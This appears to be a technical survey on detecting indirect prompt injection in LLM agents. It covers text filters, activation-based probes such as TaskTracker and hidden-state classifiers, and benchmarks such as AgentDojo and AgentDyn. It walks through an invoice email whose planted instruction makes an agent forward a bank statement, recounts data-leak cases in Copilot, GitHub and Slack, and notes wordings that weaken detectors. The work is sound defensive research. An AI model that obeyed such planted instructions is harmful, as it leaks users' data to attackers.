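# Detecting prompt injection from model activations and tool-call logs

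## What an injected prompt does to an agent and what a text filter can see

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from the text it has received so far. The attacker puts an instruction into that text, and the model follows it instead of, or as well as, the instructions of the person it is working for. With a chatbot, the result is usually a bad answer. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps, so an injected instruction can make it send an email, make a payment or delete a file. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), the security company Forcepoint warns that an agent that can send emails, run terminal commands or process payments is a high-impact target, while a browser assistant that can only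 summarise pages is a low-risk one.

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. For example, a call might name an email-search tool and give the search term "invoice". Ordinary software runs the call and appends the tool output, here a list of emails, to the text the model already has. The model then writes its next call or its final answer. A run is the ordered record of these steps, from request to answer.

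In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction, typically to get a chatbot to break its own rules. In an indirect injection, someone else plants it in content that the model will read while doing a task for the user, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. The user is then the victim and often has no chance to notice the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) found that about 70% of the injections collected from the web were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as headers, comments and metadata.

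The attack works because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. An application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and third-party content into a single text, and nothing in it reliably marks where the instructions end. Developers can add delimiters and labels, but the model processes these as more tokens. Structure helps a model keep a web page separate from its task, but doesn't guarantee it. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing injections, using four page formats across 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when the page was plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

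### One email among the invoices

Suppose a user asks an agent to list the amounts due in the invoices that arrived by email this week. The agent searches the mailbox and opens the three emails it finds. The third contains a real invoice for 410 euros and, below it, an instruction to forward the user's latest bank statement to an address outside the company. If the agent obeys, it looks up the statement, calls the email tool to send it to that address, and then returns a correct list of the three amounts. Because the list is correct, the user has no reason to check what else the agent did.

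Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, a paper on auditing an agent's actions before they run, state the general case formally. At step $t$ the agent has the user's request $q$ and a history $H_t$ of earlier calls and their outputs. From these it produces a call $a_t = (f_t, \theta_t)$, where $f_t$ is the tool's name and $\theta_t$ its arguments. The attacker cannot touch the request, the system instructions, the model or the tools, and can only insert an instruction $z_i$ into some output $o_i$ (the third email). Write $A_{\text{adv}}(z_i)$ for the set of calls that achieve what the instruction is after; in the example, any call that sends the statement to the outside address. The attack succeeds if

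$$\exists\, t > i:\quad a_t \in A_{\text{adv}}(z_i) \ \text{ and the software executes } a_t.$$

The hostile call can come at any later step $t$, even long after the agent has read the email, because the email stays in the history. The call may also use an expected tool. If the user had asked the agent to forward the invoices to an accountant, the agent would have used the email tool anyway, and the injection could have changed only the recipient.

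The attack can leave traces in the email text, the model's activations and the tool calls. The text of the third email contains the instruction. The activations, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer, differ from what they would have been without the instruction. A detector can compare the activations from before and after the email, or run a small trained classifier (a probe) on them. The tool calls now include one that sends a bank statement, although the task only required reading. A defender can check the text before the model reads it, the activations after the model reads it but before it acts, and the tool call after the model writes it but before the software runs it.

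An agent is exposed when it has just read an injection, whether or not it obeys. If it acts on the injected instruction, that is a hijack; if it carries on with the user's task, the injection is resisted. For the invoice agent, a resisted injection leaves the injected text, probably some change in the activations, and a list of tool calls that looks much like any other day's. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran six open models (models whose weights a team can host itself) through simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. With the attack format they used for their test cases, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 9–30% of runs. A detector of exposure and a detector of hijacks would therefore give different results on many runs, even if both worked as designed.

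Researchers have demonstrated indirect injection on products in use, and Kale and Vishwanath cite three cases. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a single crafted email made the assistant send internal data to an attacker without a click from the user. On GitHub, an agent read a planted message in a public issue, then copied data from its user's private repositories into a public pull request. In Slack, text posted in a public channel led the built-in assistant, Slack AI, to show the user a link that carried content out of private channels. The Slack leak was in the answer itself, so a log of tool calls alone might not contain it.

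### What a text filter receives and returns

A text filter classifies content by its words alone. In an agent, it usually sits between the tool and the model. It receives all or part of a tool output and returns a score for how much the text resembles an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the software drops the chunk or the whole output, or passes it to a slower and more expensive check. Wang and colleagues compared their method with three filters that remove content, ProtectAI, PromptGuard 2 and PIGuard, and report that such filters both miss attacks and remove material that the task needed. For example, dropping the whole third email would stop the theft but also leave 410 euros off the user's list.

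Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text in a tool output that instructs the agent to do something different from what the user asked for, so whether a passage is an injection depends on the user's request as well as the passage. Suppose an email contains an instruction to send the latest bank statement to a certain address. Following it may simply be the task if the user told the agent to deal with whatever the accountant writes, but it is a data leak if the user wanted a list of amounts due. A filter that receives only the email can't distinguish these cases. Giving it the user's request as well helps, but the filter must then infer what the request implies, which is harder than recognising suspicious wording.

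Ordinary email also contains many instructions to people. A request to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop, for example, is harmless because it is addressed to a human reader and gives the agent nothing to do.

Wording alone can't reliably identify an injection, because tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and got 31,206 matches, of which a partly manual review confirmed 15,387, just under half. Google ran a similar search and found that most simple matches were harmless, many of them in research papers and security articles. It had to add a language model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the document, and then a human review.

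A phrase list is a crude filter. A trained classifier should do better, though how much better depends partly on its training examples. Kale and Vishwanath designed examples to improve their probes, and the same examples also improved a filter that reads only text. Some of text filters' apparent inability to detect injections may therefore come from their training data.

### Scoring detectors and attacks

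The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless case. Suppose a detector scores two emails with injections at 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless emails at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless email, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

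AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless emails, but using the detector also requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches both attacks but flags one of the three harmless emails, a false-alarm rate of 33%. At 0.8, it raises no false alarms but misses one of the two attacks. Real monitors need false-alarm rates far below 33% because attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 tool outputs contain an injection, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 99 false alarms, about one for every attack.

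The attack success rate is the share of injection attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, so three hijacks in 20 attempts make 15%. It describes the agent together with any defences around it. The rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that does nothing has a rate of zero. Results for CaMeL, a defence that constrains an agent with explicit policies on how information may flow, show this problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites results from AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents under attack, in which every model evaluated with CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero but also completed no user tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore report the attack success rate, task completion under attack and task completion without an attack for each defence.

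### The benchmarks

Most measurements of agents under attack come from simulated environments. AgentDojo simulates four applications: banking, an office workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack, and travel booking. Each has its own tools, user tasks such as paying a bill, and attacker tasks such as sending money to a given account. There are 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Each case combines a user task with an attacker task, whose text the benchmark places in the application's data, for example in a file or an email, in one of several formats. Researchers can also run the same user task without an injection for comparison. The invoice example would fit into the workspace application with little change.

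*AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name with 60 user tasks, 20 in each of three suites (GitHub, shopping and daily life). It pairs each user task with every injection task in its suite (9 for GitHub, 9 for shopping and 10 for daily life), which gives 560 attack cases. The user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, and runs are longer than in AgentDojo. The content also includes legitimate instructions from third parties, so a defence that strips out every instruction fails the user.

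*AutoDojo* sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Only 18 are fully specified; 30 leave open a parameter, such as an address or an amount, and 12 leave open the action itself. In the latter 42 tasks, the agent has to find the missing parameter or action, most naturally in the content it reads. AgentDyn is therefore the better test of the problem with the accountant's email, where only the user's request distinguishes a proper instruction from a hostile one.

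InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) has the same basic parts as the other two: user tasks, injection tasks, a set of tools, and an environment that the tools act on.

### How often attacks succeed, and how common they are

Developers publish attack success rates for their own models in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing at release. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Such rates depend on the number of attempts. An attacker who succeeded on 1% of independent attempts would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15.

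Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The attack success rate was 3.7% without additional safeguards and zero with them. One safeguard scans incoming data for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions before they run, so the zero is a result for the model and both safeguards combined. The true rate could still be above zero. If attacks succeeded in 2% of scenarios, a test of 129 would show no successful attacks about 7% of the time. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

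Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, matches or outperforms it on every injection evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model, dated 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, in October. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), in coding and computer use it largely matches Anthropic's frontier models against attackers who adapt to the defence, but it does worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. All of these figures predate Anthropic's newest models, which it presented in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

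These tests, which a developer ran on its own products, suggest that a single attempt against one of the best models now rarely works. They provide little evidence about the smaller open models that many teams run. For those, the 9–30% range from Kale and Vishwanath is more relevant, though it comes from a different test.

Khodayari and colleagues have the best count of injections on the public web. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections in 1.2 billion URLs. These were on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through two services that scan internet-facing machines, for a total of 15,387. Only 13 of these aimed to steal data, as the invoice email does. More than half tried to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce garbage, and several thousand were defensive,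 such as notices from site owners that forbid AI crawlers to reuse personal information. The search relied on known phrases, so it missed injections in unfamiliar wording, and the true number on those pages is higher.

There is less evidence about the trend. A Google study from April 2026, covered by Help Net Security and other trade outlets, reported a 32% relative increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google repeated its scan on several versions of Common Crawl and counted injections aimed at data theft or destruction as malicious. The study gives no counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and three months is a short time. Most of what the researchers found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Forcepoint reported a more purposeful example the same week, a page with a complete PayPal transaction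 written out for agents that can make payments. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and neither it nor Forcepoint's search of public websites covers private mailboxes, where the invoice email would arrive.

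## Comparing a model's activations before and after it reads outside text

In the invoice example, a text filter classifies the third email by its wording. A team that runs the model itself can also measure how reading the email changes the model's activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues introduced this kind of detector in *Get my drift?* (2024) and released it as a toolkit called TaskTracker. It is meant to detect task drift, their term for when outside text causes the model to depart from the user's instructions, even harmlessly.

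### Layers, the residual stream and the last token

A language model represents each token as a vector and updates that vector in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it:

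$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is what the feed-forward step adds. This running sum is the residual stream, and the activation at a given layer is its value at that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of these models. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to score every candidate for the next token.

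Attention lets a token's vector depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token is therefore the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later injection detector, also reads the last token's vector, because it gathers information from everything before it and directly determines what the model writes next. If an email has changed what the model is about to do, the change should show up in that vector.

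The last token's activation represents the task only imperfectly. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that task representations that transfer to other prompts tend to form only at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. According to *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), a model also represents the same task differently depending on whether the prompt describes it or gives examples. The wording around the two activations that a detector compares should therefore be as similar as possible.

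### Record, subtract, classify

TaskTracker wraps the user's request in a template that asks the model to complete a sentence listing the requests it is about to execute. The software records the last token's activation at every layer and stops before the model writes the list. It then repeats the process with the user's request and the outside text together in the same template. Both inputs end in the same words, so much of the difference between their activations should come from the outside text.

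Write $x_{\text{pri}}$ for the user's request, $x$ for the request plus the outside text, $T$ for the template and $h_\ell$ for the last token's activation at layer $\ell$. The activation delta is

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(T(x)) - h_\ell(T(x_{\text{pri}})).$$

Clean text also moves the activation, because the model now has an invoice to work with. The detector has to learn which movements go with an injection. The simpler of TaskTracker's two probes is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the delta by a learned weight, adds a learned constant (the bias) and converts the result to a probability:

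$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here is an invented example with three numbers per activation instead of thousands. The weights are (1, −1, 1) and the bias is −1.

| | Activation | Delta | Weighted sum plus bias | Probability of injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the request only | (0.2, 1.0, −0.3) | | | |
| After clean text | (0.3, 0.9, −0.3) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.0) | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 | 0.31 |
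| After poisoned text | (1.1, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.9, −0.6, 0.9) | 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe passes the clean text and flags the poisoned text, which contains an injection.

The second probe learns a distance. A small neural network $E$ converts the activations from several layers into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its training examples are triplets: a request alone, the request with clean text, and a request with poisoned text. The training procedure adjusts $E$ to reduce the triplet loss,

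$$L = \max\left(0,\ \lVert E_{\text{pri}} - E_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2 - \lVert E_{\text{pri}} - E_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin that Abdelnabi and colleagues set to 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the poisoned version is further from the request than the clean version by at least the margin. If $E$ left the invented activations unchanged, the squared distances would be 0.02 and 1.98, and this triplet would need no more training. Randomly assembled triplets soon became too easy in this way, and the resulting network generalised poorly. The researchers therefore searched each batch for poisoned examples that still produced a loss. In use, the detector flags outside text when the distance exceeds a threshold.

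Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried letting the models finish their lists of requests and reading the answers, but the models often listed vague requests, such as understanding the context, or tasks that nobody had given them. The template may be unnecessary, since the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 at layer 15 in a trial on Mistral 7B without it. A detector without the template could reuse activations that the model computes anyway. The distance probe was less reliable in this trial. It reached 0.990 when trained on layer 15 alone but fell to 0.604 when trained on layers 17–32 together.

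### Training on harmless instructions

The dataset has more than 500,000 examples, each made of a user request and a passage. The training passages come from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Most of the requests are questions about the passage, and some are general tasks such as translation. Each of the 418,110 clean training examples has a poisoned counterpart, which has the same request and passage but adds an instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the passage. These added instructions are harmless, such as trivia questions and everyday writing tasks. The training set contains no jailbreaks or malicious requests.

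Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted coding tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its own rules) into the test set, often after phrases typical of real attacks. The training data contained no attacks, so a probe could not pass this test by recognizing attack vocabulary it had learned in training.

The test set is flawed, though, because its clean and injected halves differ in more than the injection. According to the paper's appendix, the clean passages come from HotPotQA, a question set with longer texts, while the coding tasks and harmful requests were inserted into SQuAD passages. The probe was trained on matched pairs, so it probably did not learn to use this difference, but tests with SQuAD passages in both halves are better evidence.

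The researchers trained separate probes for six open models. The table gives the linear probe's AUROC on the test set at five layers, with layers numbered from zero.

| Layer | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Phi-3 14B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.724 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.616 | 0.829 | 0.668 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
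| 23 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 31 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The probe works less well on the later of Llama-3 70B's 80 layers. Its AUROC is 0.968 at layer 39, 0.937 at layer 63 and 0.933 at the last layer. At an AUROC of 0.994, the probe wrongly ranks a clean example above a poisoned one in about one pair in 167, compared with about one in 15 at 0.933. The distance probe declines more steeply, from 0.987 on layers 1–15 to 0.833 on layers 32–47. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't explain the declines. A team that adopts the method has to find a good layer for its own model and can't assume that the last one will do.

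Training needs less data than the size of the set suggests. With 5% of it, about 40,000 examples, the linear probe still reached 0.9986.

### Does the probe only notice a change of subject?

A probe could score well by detecting abrupt changes of topic, such as a trivia question in a paragraph about the Amazon. To test this, Abdelnabi and colleagues took two SQuAD questions about the same paragraph, used one as the user's request and injected the other. On 1,204 clean and 1,204 poisoned examples, the linear probe for Phi-3 3.8B had an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 0 and 0.999 at layers 7 to 23. The paper reports the same five values for a different experiment, in which the user and the injection ask for translations into different languages, so one set may be a copying error.

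In a harder control, the clean text also contained the injected questions. GPT-4 rewrote each question, with its answer, as a natural part of the passage. The AUROC fell to 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7, but was 0.989 at layer 15 and 0.997 at layer 23. Taken with the on-topic test, this suggests that the early layers mostly detect an extra question, while the later ones distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that is part of the passage. However, every injection in this control began with the same request to answer what followed, so a text filter that had learned that phrase could also have told the two groups apart.

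The researchers had 100 trivia questions and their opening words translated into German, French, Italian, Spanish and Arabic. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 1.20 for the translated injections, 1.35 for comparable English ones and 0.55 for clean text, so about four-fifths of the gap between English injections and clean text remained. All five languages are widely used, so the result is little evidence about languages that are rare in training data, which attackers have used to get around safeguards.

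An injection's phrasing can matter more than the language it is written in. The training injections had a lead-in sentence that urged the model to follow them. When the researchers replaced it with a plain request to answer, the activation distance for Llama-3 8B dropped from 1.30 to 0.67, compared with 0.20 for clean text. Long jailbreaks also produced smaller distances than short instructions in some models. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a long injection weakens the contrast between instruction and data, which would give attackers a reason to write longer injections.

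They also tried two handwritten attacks on the detector. One told the model to carry out the new instructions but never mention them, and the other presented the injected task as a step towards completing the user's task. Across three models, average distances stayed between 1.00 and 1.65 for the attacks, compared with 0.18 to 0.55 for clean text. Neither attack used an optimiser to search for wording that would lower the distance, so they are a mild test.

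The distance can also help locate an injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave Mixtral the outside text one word at a time and recomputed the distance after each word. In 2,300 poisoned examples, the average distance began to rise at the start of the injected instruction and kept rising as the model read more of it. In the clean example they plot, the distance fluctuated at a lower level. For the third email, the distance should stay low through the 410 euros and climb at the instruction to forward the statement. Software could then remove the instruction and keep the invoice, although they leave removal to future work.

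### Comparison with text filters

On the TaskTracker test set, the linear probe for Phi-3 14B scored 0.996, compared with 0.988 for Prompt Shields, Microsoft's proprietary text filter, and 0.974 for Prompt Guard, Meta's open filter. All three scores are close to the maximum, so the comparison does little to show which detector is better.

A private set of about 13,000 cases was harder. It included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, unusual encodings, code, synthetic emails and subtly phrased injections.

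| Detector | AUROC on the private set |
|---|---|
| TaskTracker, not trained on this kind of data | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on it | 0.989 |
| Proprietary text filter, trained on similar data | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.728 |

Without retraining, the probe did far better than Prompt Guard and somewhat worse than the proprietary filter. Retraining raised its score by 0.055, which is more than its final lead of 0.030 over that filter. These results show that the probe can work on unfamiliar material and that a modest amount of relevant data improves it a great deal. They are weaker evidence that activations contain information the text lacks. Testing that would require a probe and a text filter with the same training examples and comparable tuning. Outsiders can't check how close this comparison came because neither the data nor the filter is public. Training data matters for text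 filters too, since Kale and Vishwanath found that their improved examples helped both kinds of detector.

Two filters are also a small sample. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two others on unfamiliar data. ProtectAI's filter caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless text. Deepset's caught almost all injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless text. A probe could therefore outperform either filter and still not be good enough to use.

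### Results from other teams

Microsoft has released trained probes with the toolkit, so other researchers can test them. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested TaskTracker with Llama-3 8B on 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples. TaskTracker missed 6.1% of the injections and flagged 3.7% of the clean texts. Prompt Guard missed 1.2% but flagged 69.9% of the clean texts, and ProtectAI's filter missed 46.5%. These results support the original claim on short, single-step tasks.

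In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the released detector was 89–96% accurate on Wikipedia and news articles. Its accuracy dropped to about 71% when the injected instruction resembled the user's, for example when the user wanted a news article in Chinese and the injection asked for Japanese. TaskTracker's own translation test had given an AUROC of up to 0.999 on nearly the same problem. A detector can have a high AUROC but low accuracy if it ranks cases well but its threshold is wrong for new data. Accuracy at the threshold is the measure that matters to a user. The tests also used different texts, and possibly different models.

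Zou and colleagues found a more serious problem with long documents. TaskTracker flagged at most 5% of clean texts in four sets of short texts, but 86% and 71% in two sets of long ones. This is plausibly because the probe learned from paragraphs, and a long clean document moves the activation about as far as a short poisoned paragraph. An agent that reads whole web pages would often trigger these false alarms. Across eight attack sets, TaskTracker missed an average of 32% of injections, but only 3% of those from its own data. The text filter PIGuard also missed 3% of the injections from TaskTracker's data, but it missed nearly all of those in several other sets. All three teams were presenting rival detectors and had little reason to tune TaskTracker for their data, so a retrained version might perform better.

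PIShield uses a single recording, with no earlier one to compare it against. It gives the model the outside text alone, reads the last token's activation at one layer and applies a linear probe. Zou and colleagues report average rates of 0.5% for false alarms and 1.4% for missed injections, so a detector can do well on these benchmarks without subtracting one recording from another.

The user's request should matter more in cases like the accountant's email, where the same instruction is proper for one user and hostile for another. PIShield will always give that email the same score for both users. A delta can differ between them, because the request is part of both the before and after recordings. But every instruction inserted in outside text counts as an attack in TaskTracker's training data, so the probe had no examples of inserted instructions that the user would want the model to follow.

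These tests all use one request and one body of text. In a long agent run, the model's activations before it reads a third email already reflect the first two emails and several tool calls. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) studies agents in that situation, and it also reads a single activation without subtracting an earlier one.

### Reading an instruction and carrying it out

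Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked whether the distance depends on whether the attack succeeds. They ran the poisoned examples without the template, as a real application would, and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer executed the injected task, refused it or showed no sign of it. The average distances were similar in all three groups. TaskTracker therefore detects exposure to an injected instruction, and would flag the invoice agent whether or not it forwarded the bank statement. The researchers consider this an advantage because detecting a new instruction is easier than predicting whether an attack will work.

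Yet they also suggest that activations may better reflect which instructions a model is likely to execute. They tested 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. The user asked the model to summarise a conversation, so the model should have treated any instructions in it as text to summarise. With a plain request, the average distance on Mixtral was 1.15. It fell to 1.03 when the request marked off the conversation and told the model not to follow instructions in it. A more emphatic version lowered it to 0.54, about the same as the 0.55 for ordinary clean text.

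The researchers changed the request and recorded the distance, but did not report how often the model followed instructions in the conversations, so this experiment doesn't measure obedience. The two findings are compatible if the distance reflects whether the model processes a passage as an instruction addressed to it, which happens before it acts. On this reading, a firm request can lower the distance by preventing that processing, while the distance stays high if the model processes the passage as an instruction but refuses to follow it. A result from Wen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Their detector, which also uses the model's internal signals, was 99.6% accurate with Llama-3.1-8B after it was trained to follow instructions and 74% accurate with the base version, which lacks that training.

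The answers with no sign of the injected task are harder to explain, since one would expect a low distance if the model had overlooked the instruction. The researchers generated only one answer per example, so some of those attacks might have worked on another attempt. The template could also contribute, because it asks the model what it is about to execute, which may make an instruction more prominent in the measurement than in a normal run. The distance probe was also trained only to separate clean from poisoned text, so the activations could differ between obeyed and resisted injections even if the distance does not.

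Abdelnabi and colleagues say they do not know what the activations capture. It could be the meaning of the tasks or something structural, such as the position of instructions in the text. Some early layers already detect drift, which may favour the structural explanation. In the WildChat result, harmless conversations with the plain request averaged 1.15 and translated injections averaged 1.20. Whichever explanation is right, a threshold low enough to catch most of those injections would also flag many people who only wanted a chat summarised.

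## Linear probes that read an agent just before it acts

TaskTracker compares one activation from before the model reads outside text with one from after. An agent's run has no single before and after, because tool outputs arrive over several steps. The agent's context mixes the user's request with its own earlier calls and text from many authors, and an injection may arrive late or never. The injected task can also look ordinary, since it may be something users sometimes request, such as forwarding a bank statement.

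In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Jianshuo Dong, Yiming Liu and colleagues tested whether a linear probe can detect exposure in such runs from a single activation.

### One reading before every reply

A detection point is the moment just before the model writes a reply, which may be a tool call or the final answer. Its label is positive if the latest tool output contains injected text and negative otherwise, whether or not the agent obeys it. The labels for a hijacked version of the invoice run would be as follows.

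| What the agent has just received | Label |
|---|---|
| The user's request | negative |
| Search results listing three emails | negative |
| First email | negative |
| Second email | negative |
| Third email, with the injection | positive |
| The bank statement, which it looked up because of the injection | negative |

The last row matters in practice because a perfect probe for this label would raise only one alarm, after the third email, and none while the agent prepares to send the statement. The monitoring software therefore has to act on that alarm or store it. Dong and colleagues also tried a label that stays positive once an injection has appeared anywhere in the history. An injection from several steps back was harder to detect than a fresh one. On Qwen3-8B, probes for the second label had an AUROC of 0.874 to 0.932 on held-out data, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for the original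 label.

The model processes its whole input before it writes anything. Chat software separates the speakers with special tokens, and the input normally ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. The researchers record the activations at this marker in every layer. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe doesn't need a second pass.

They then rescale each number in the activation by its average and spread in the training data. The probe is a logistic regression like TaskTracker's, applied to the rescaled activation $h$ instead of a delta, with score $z$ and probability $p$:

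$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z)$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ to reduce the average loss over $N$ labelled detection points, where $y_i$ is 1 for an exposed agent and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

A score of 1.4 gives a probability of 0.80. That example adds 0.22 to the training loss if the agent has just read an injection, and 1.62 if it hasn't. The gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weights is $(p-y)h$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is the label and $h$ is the activation vector, so confident mistakes change the probe most. Each layer gets its own probe, which has 4,096 weights and a bias when the activations have 4,096 numbers. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, the best small neural network reached 0.955 on held-out data, below the linear probe's average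 of 0.964 over four layers.

### What the test holds out

Dong and colleagues combined AgentDojo's four applications with six attack formats and four system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the agent). Two of the prompts include safety reminders. One attack format does not apply to the office workspace, which leaves 92 valid settings. They collected about 61,000 runs for each of seven models and about 14,800 for the largest, Kimi-K3. AgentDojo's injections appear only when the agent opens the item that contains them, so in many runs the agent never sees the planted attack.

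Training uses eight settings, which combine two applications (Slack and the office workspace), two attack formats and two system prompts. The strict test uses 16 settings in which the application, the attack format and the system prompt are all new, so a probe trained on Slack messages has to work on bank bills and hotel reviews.

The test attack formats are only partly new, because two of the four contain the same formatted block as one of the two training formats. The block addresses the model and carries the user's signature. The training format puts some extra text in front of it, and one of the test formats adds a list of tool calls. The system prompts may not have varied at all. Kale and Vishwanath reran the released code and found that its configuration file defines only the default prompt and that AgentDojo falls back to the default for names it doesn't recognise. If the original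 runs used the same file, they all used the default prompt, and the test held out two things instead of three. The original paper prints all four prompts, so the researchers may have used a fuller file.

### Results on eight open models

The models range from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The table gives the AUROC on the strict test at each model's best layer.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | AUROC |
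|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.934 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.951 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.948 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.960 |

These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.977 for Kimi-K3, but the overall range is 0.934 to 0.979 either way. Probes with random weights averaged between 0.46 and 0.59, so the signal is not present in just any direction. Model size makes no obvious difference, and the smallest model has the highest score.

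More varied training data generally helped, but the probe for GLM-5.2 still scored 0.944 when trained on one setting instead of eight.

Dong and colleagues picked the layers in this table by their scores on the strict test itself. They state this and present the figures as the strongest signal in each model, not as the performance of a method for choosing layers. A team that deploys a probe has to choose its layer beforehand and should expect a somewhat lower score, by an amount that depends on how much the layers differ. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, the average over all layers was 0.948 and the best was 0.976, so a poor choice would usually lower the score only slightly. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average was 0.718 and the best was 0.926. Training scores were a poor guide to choosing a layer there, because they averaged 0.982 across the layers, including those that transferred badly.

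Kale and Vishwanath provide a check because they chose each layer using only training data. Their version of the probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 on six models in applications it had not been trained on, including 0.99 on Qwen3.5-9B. But it had trained on all six attack formats, which makes the test easier. So when the attack format is familiar, high scores don't depend on using test results to choose the layer. For new formats, the published figures are best read as upper estimates. They are probably close to what a team would get for Qwen3-8B, and possibly well above it for Qwen3.5-9B. Kale and Vishwanath also dispute what any score on this kind of test proves, because position in the conversation and text length also predict the label.

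### Layer and token position

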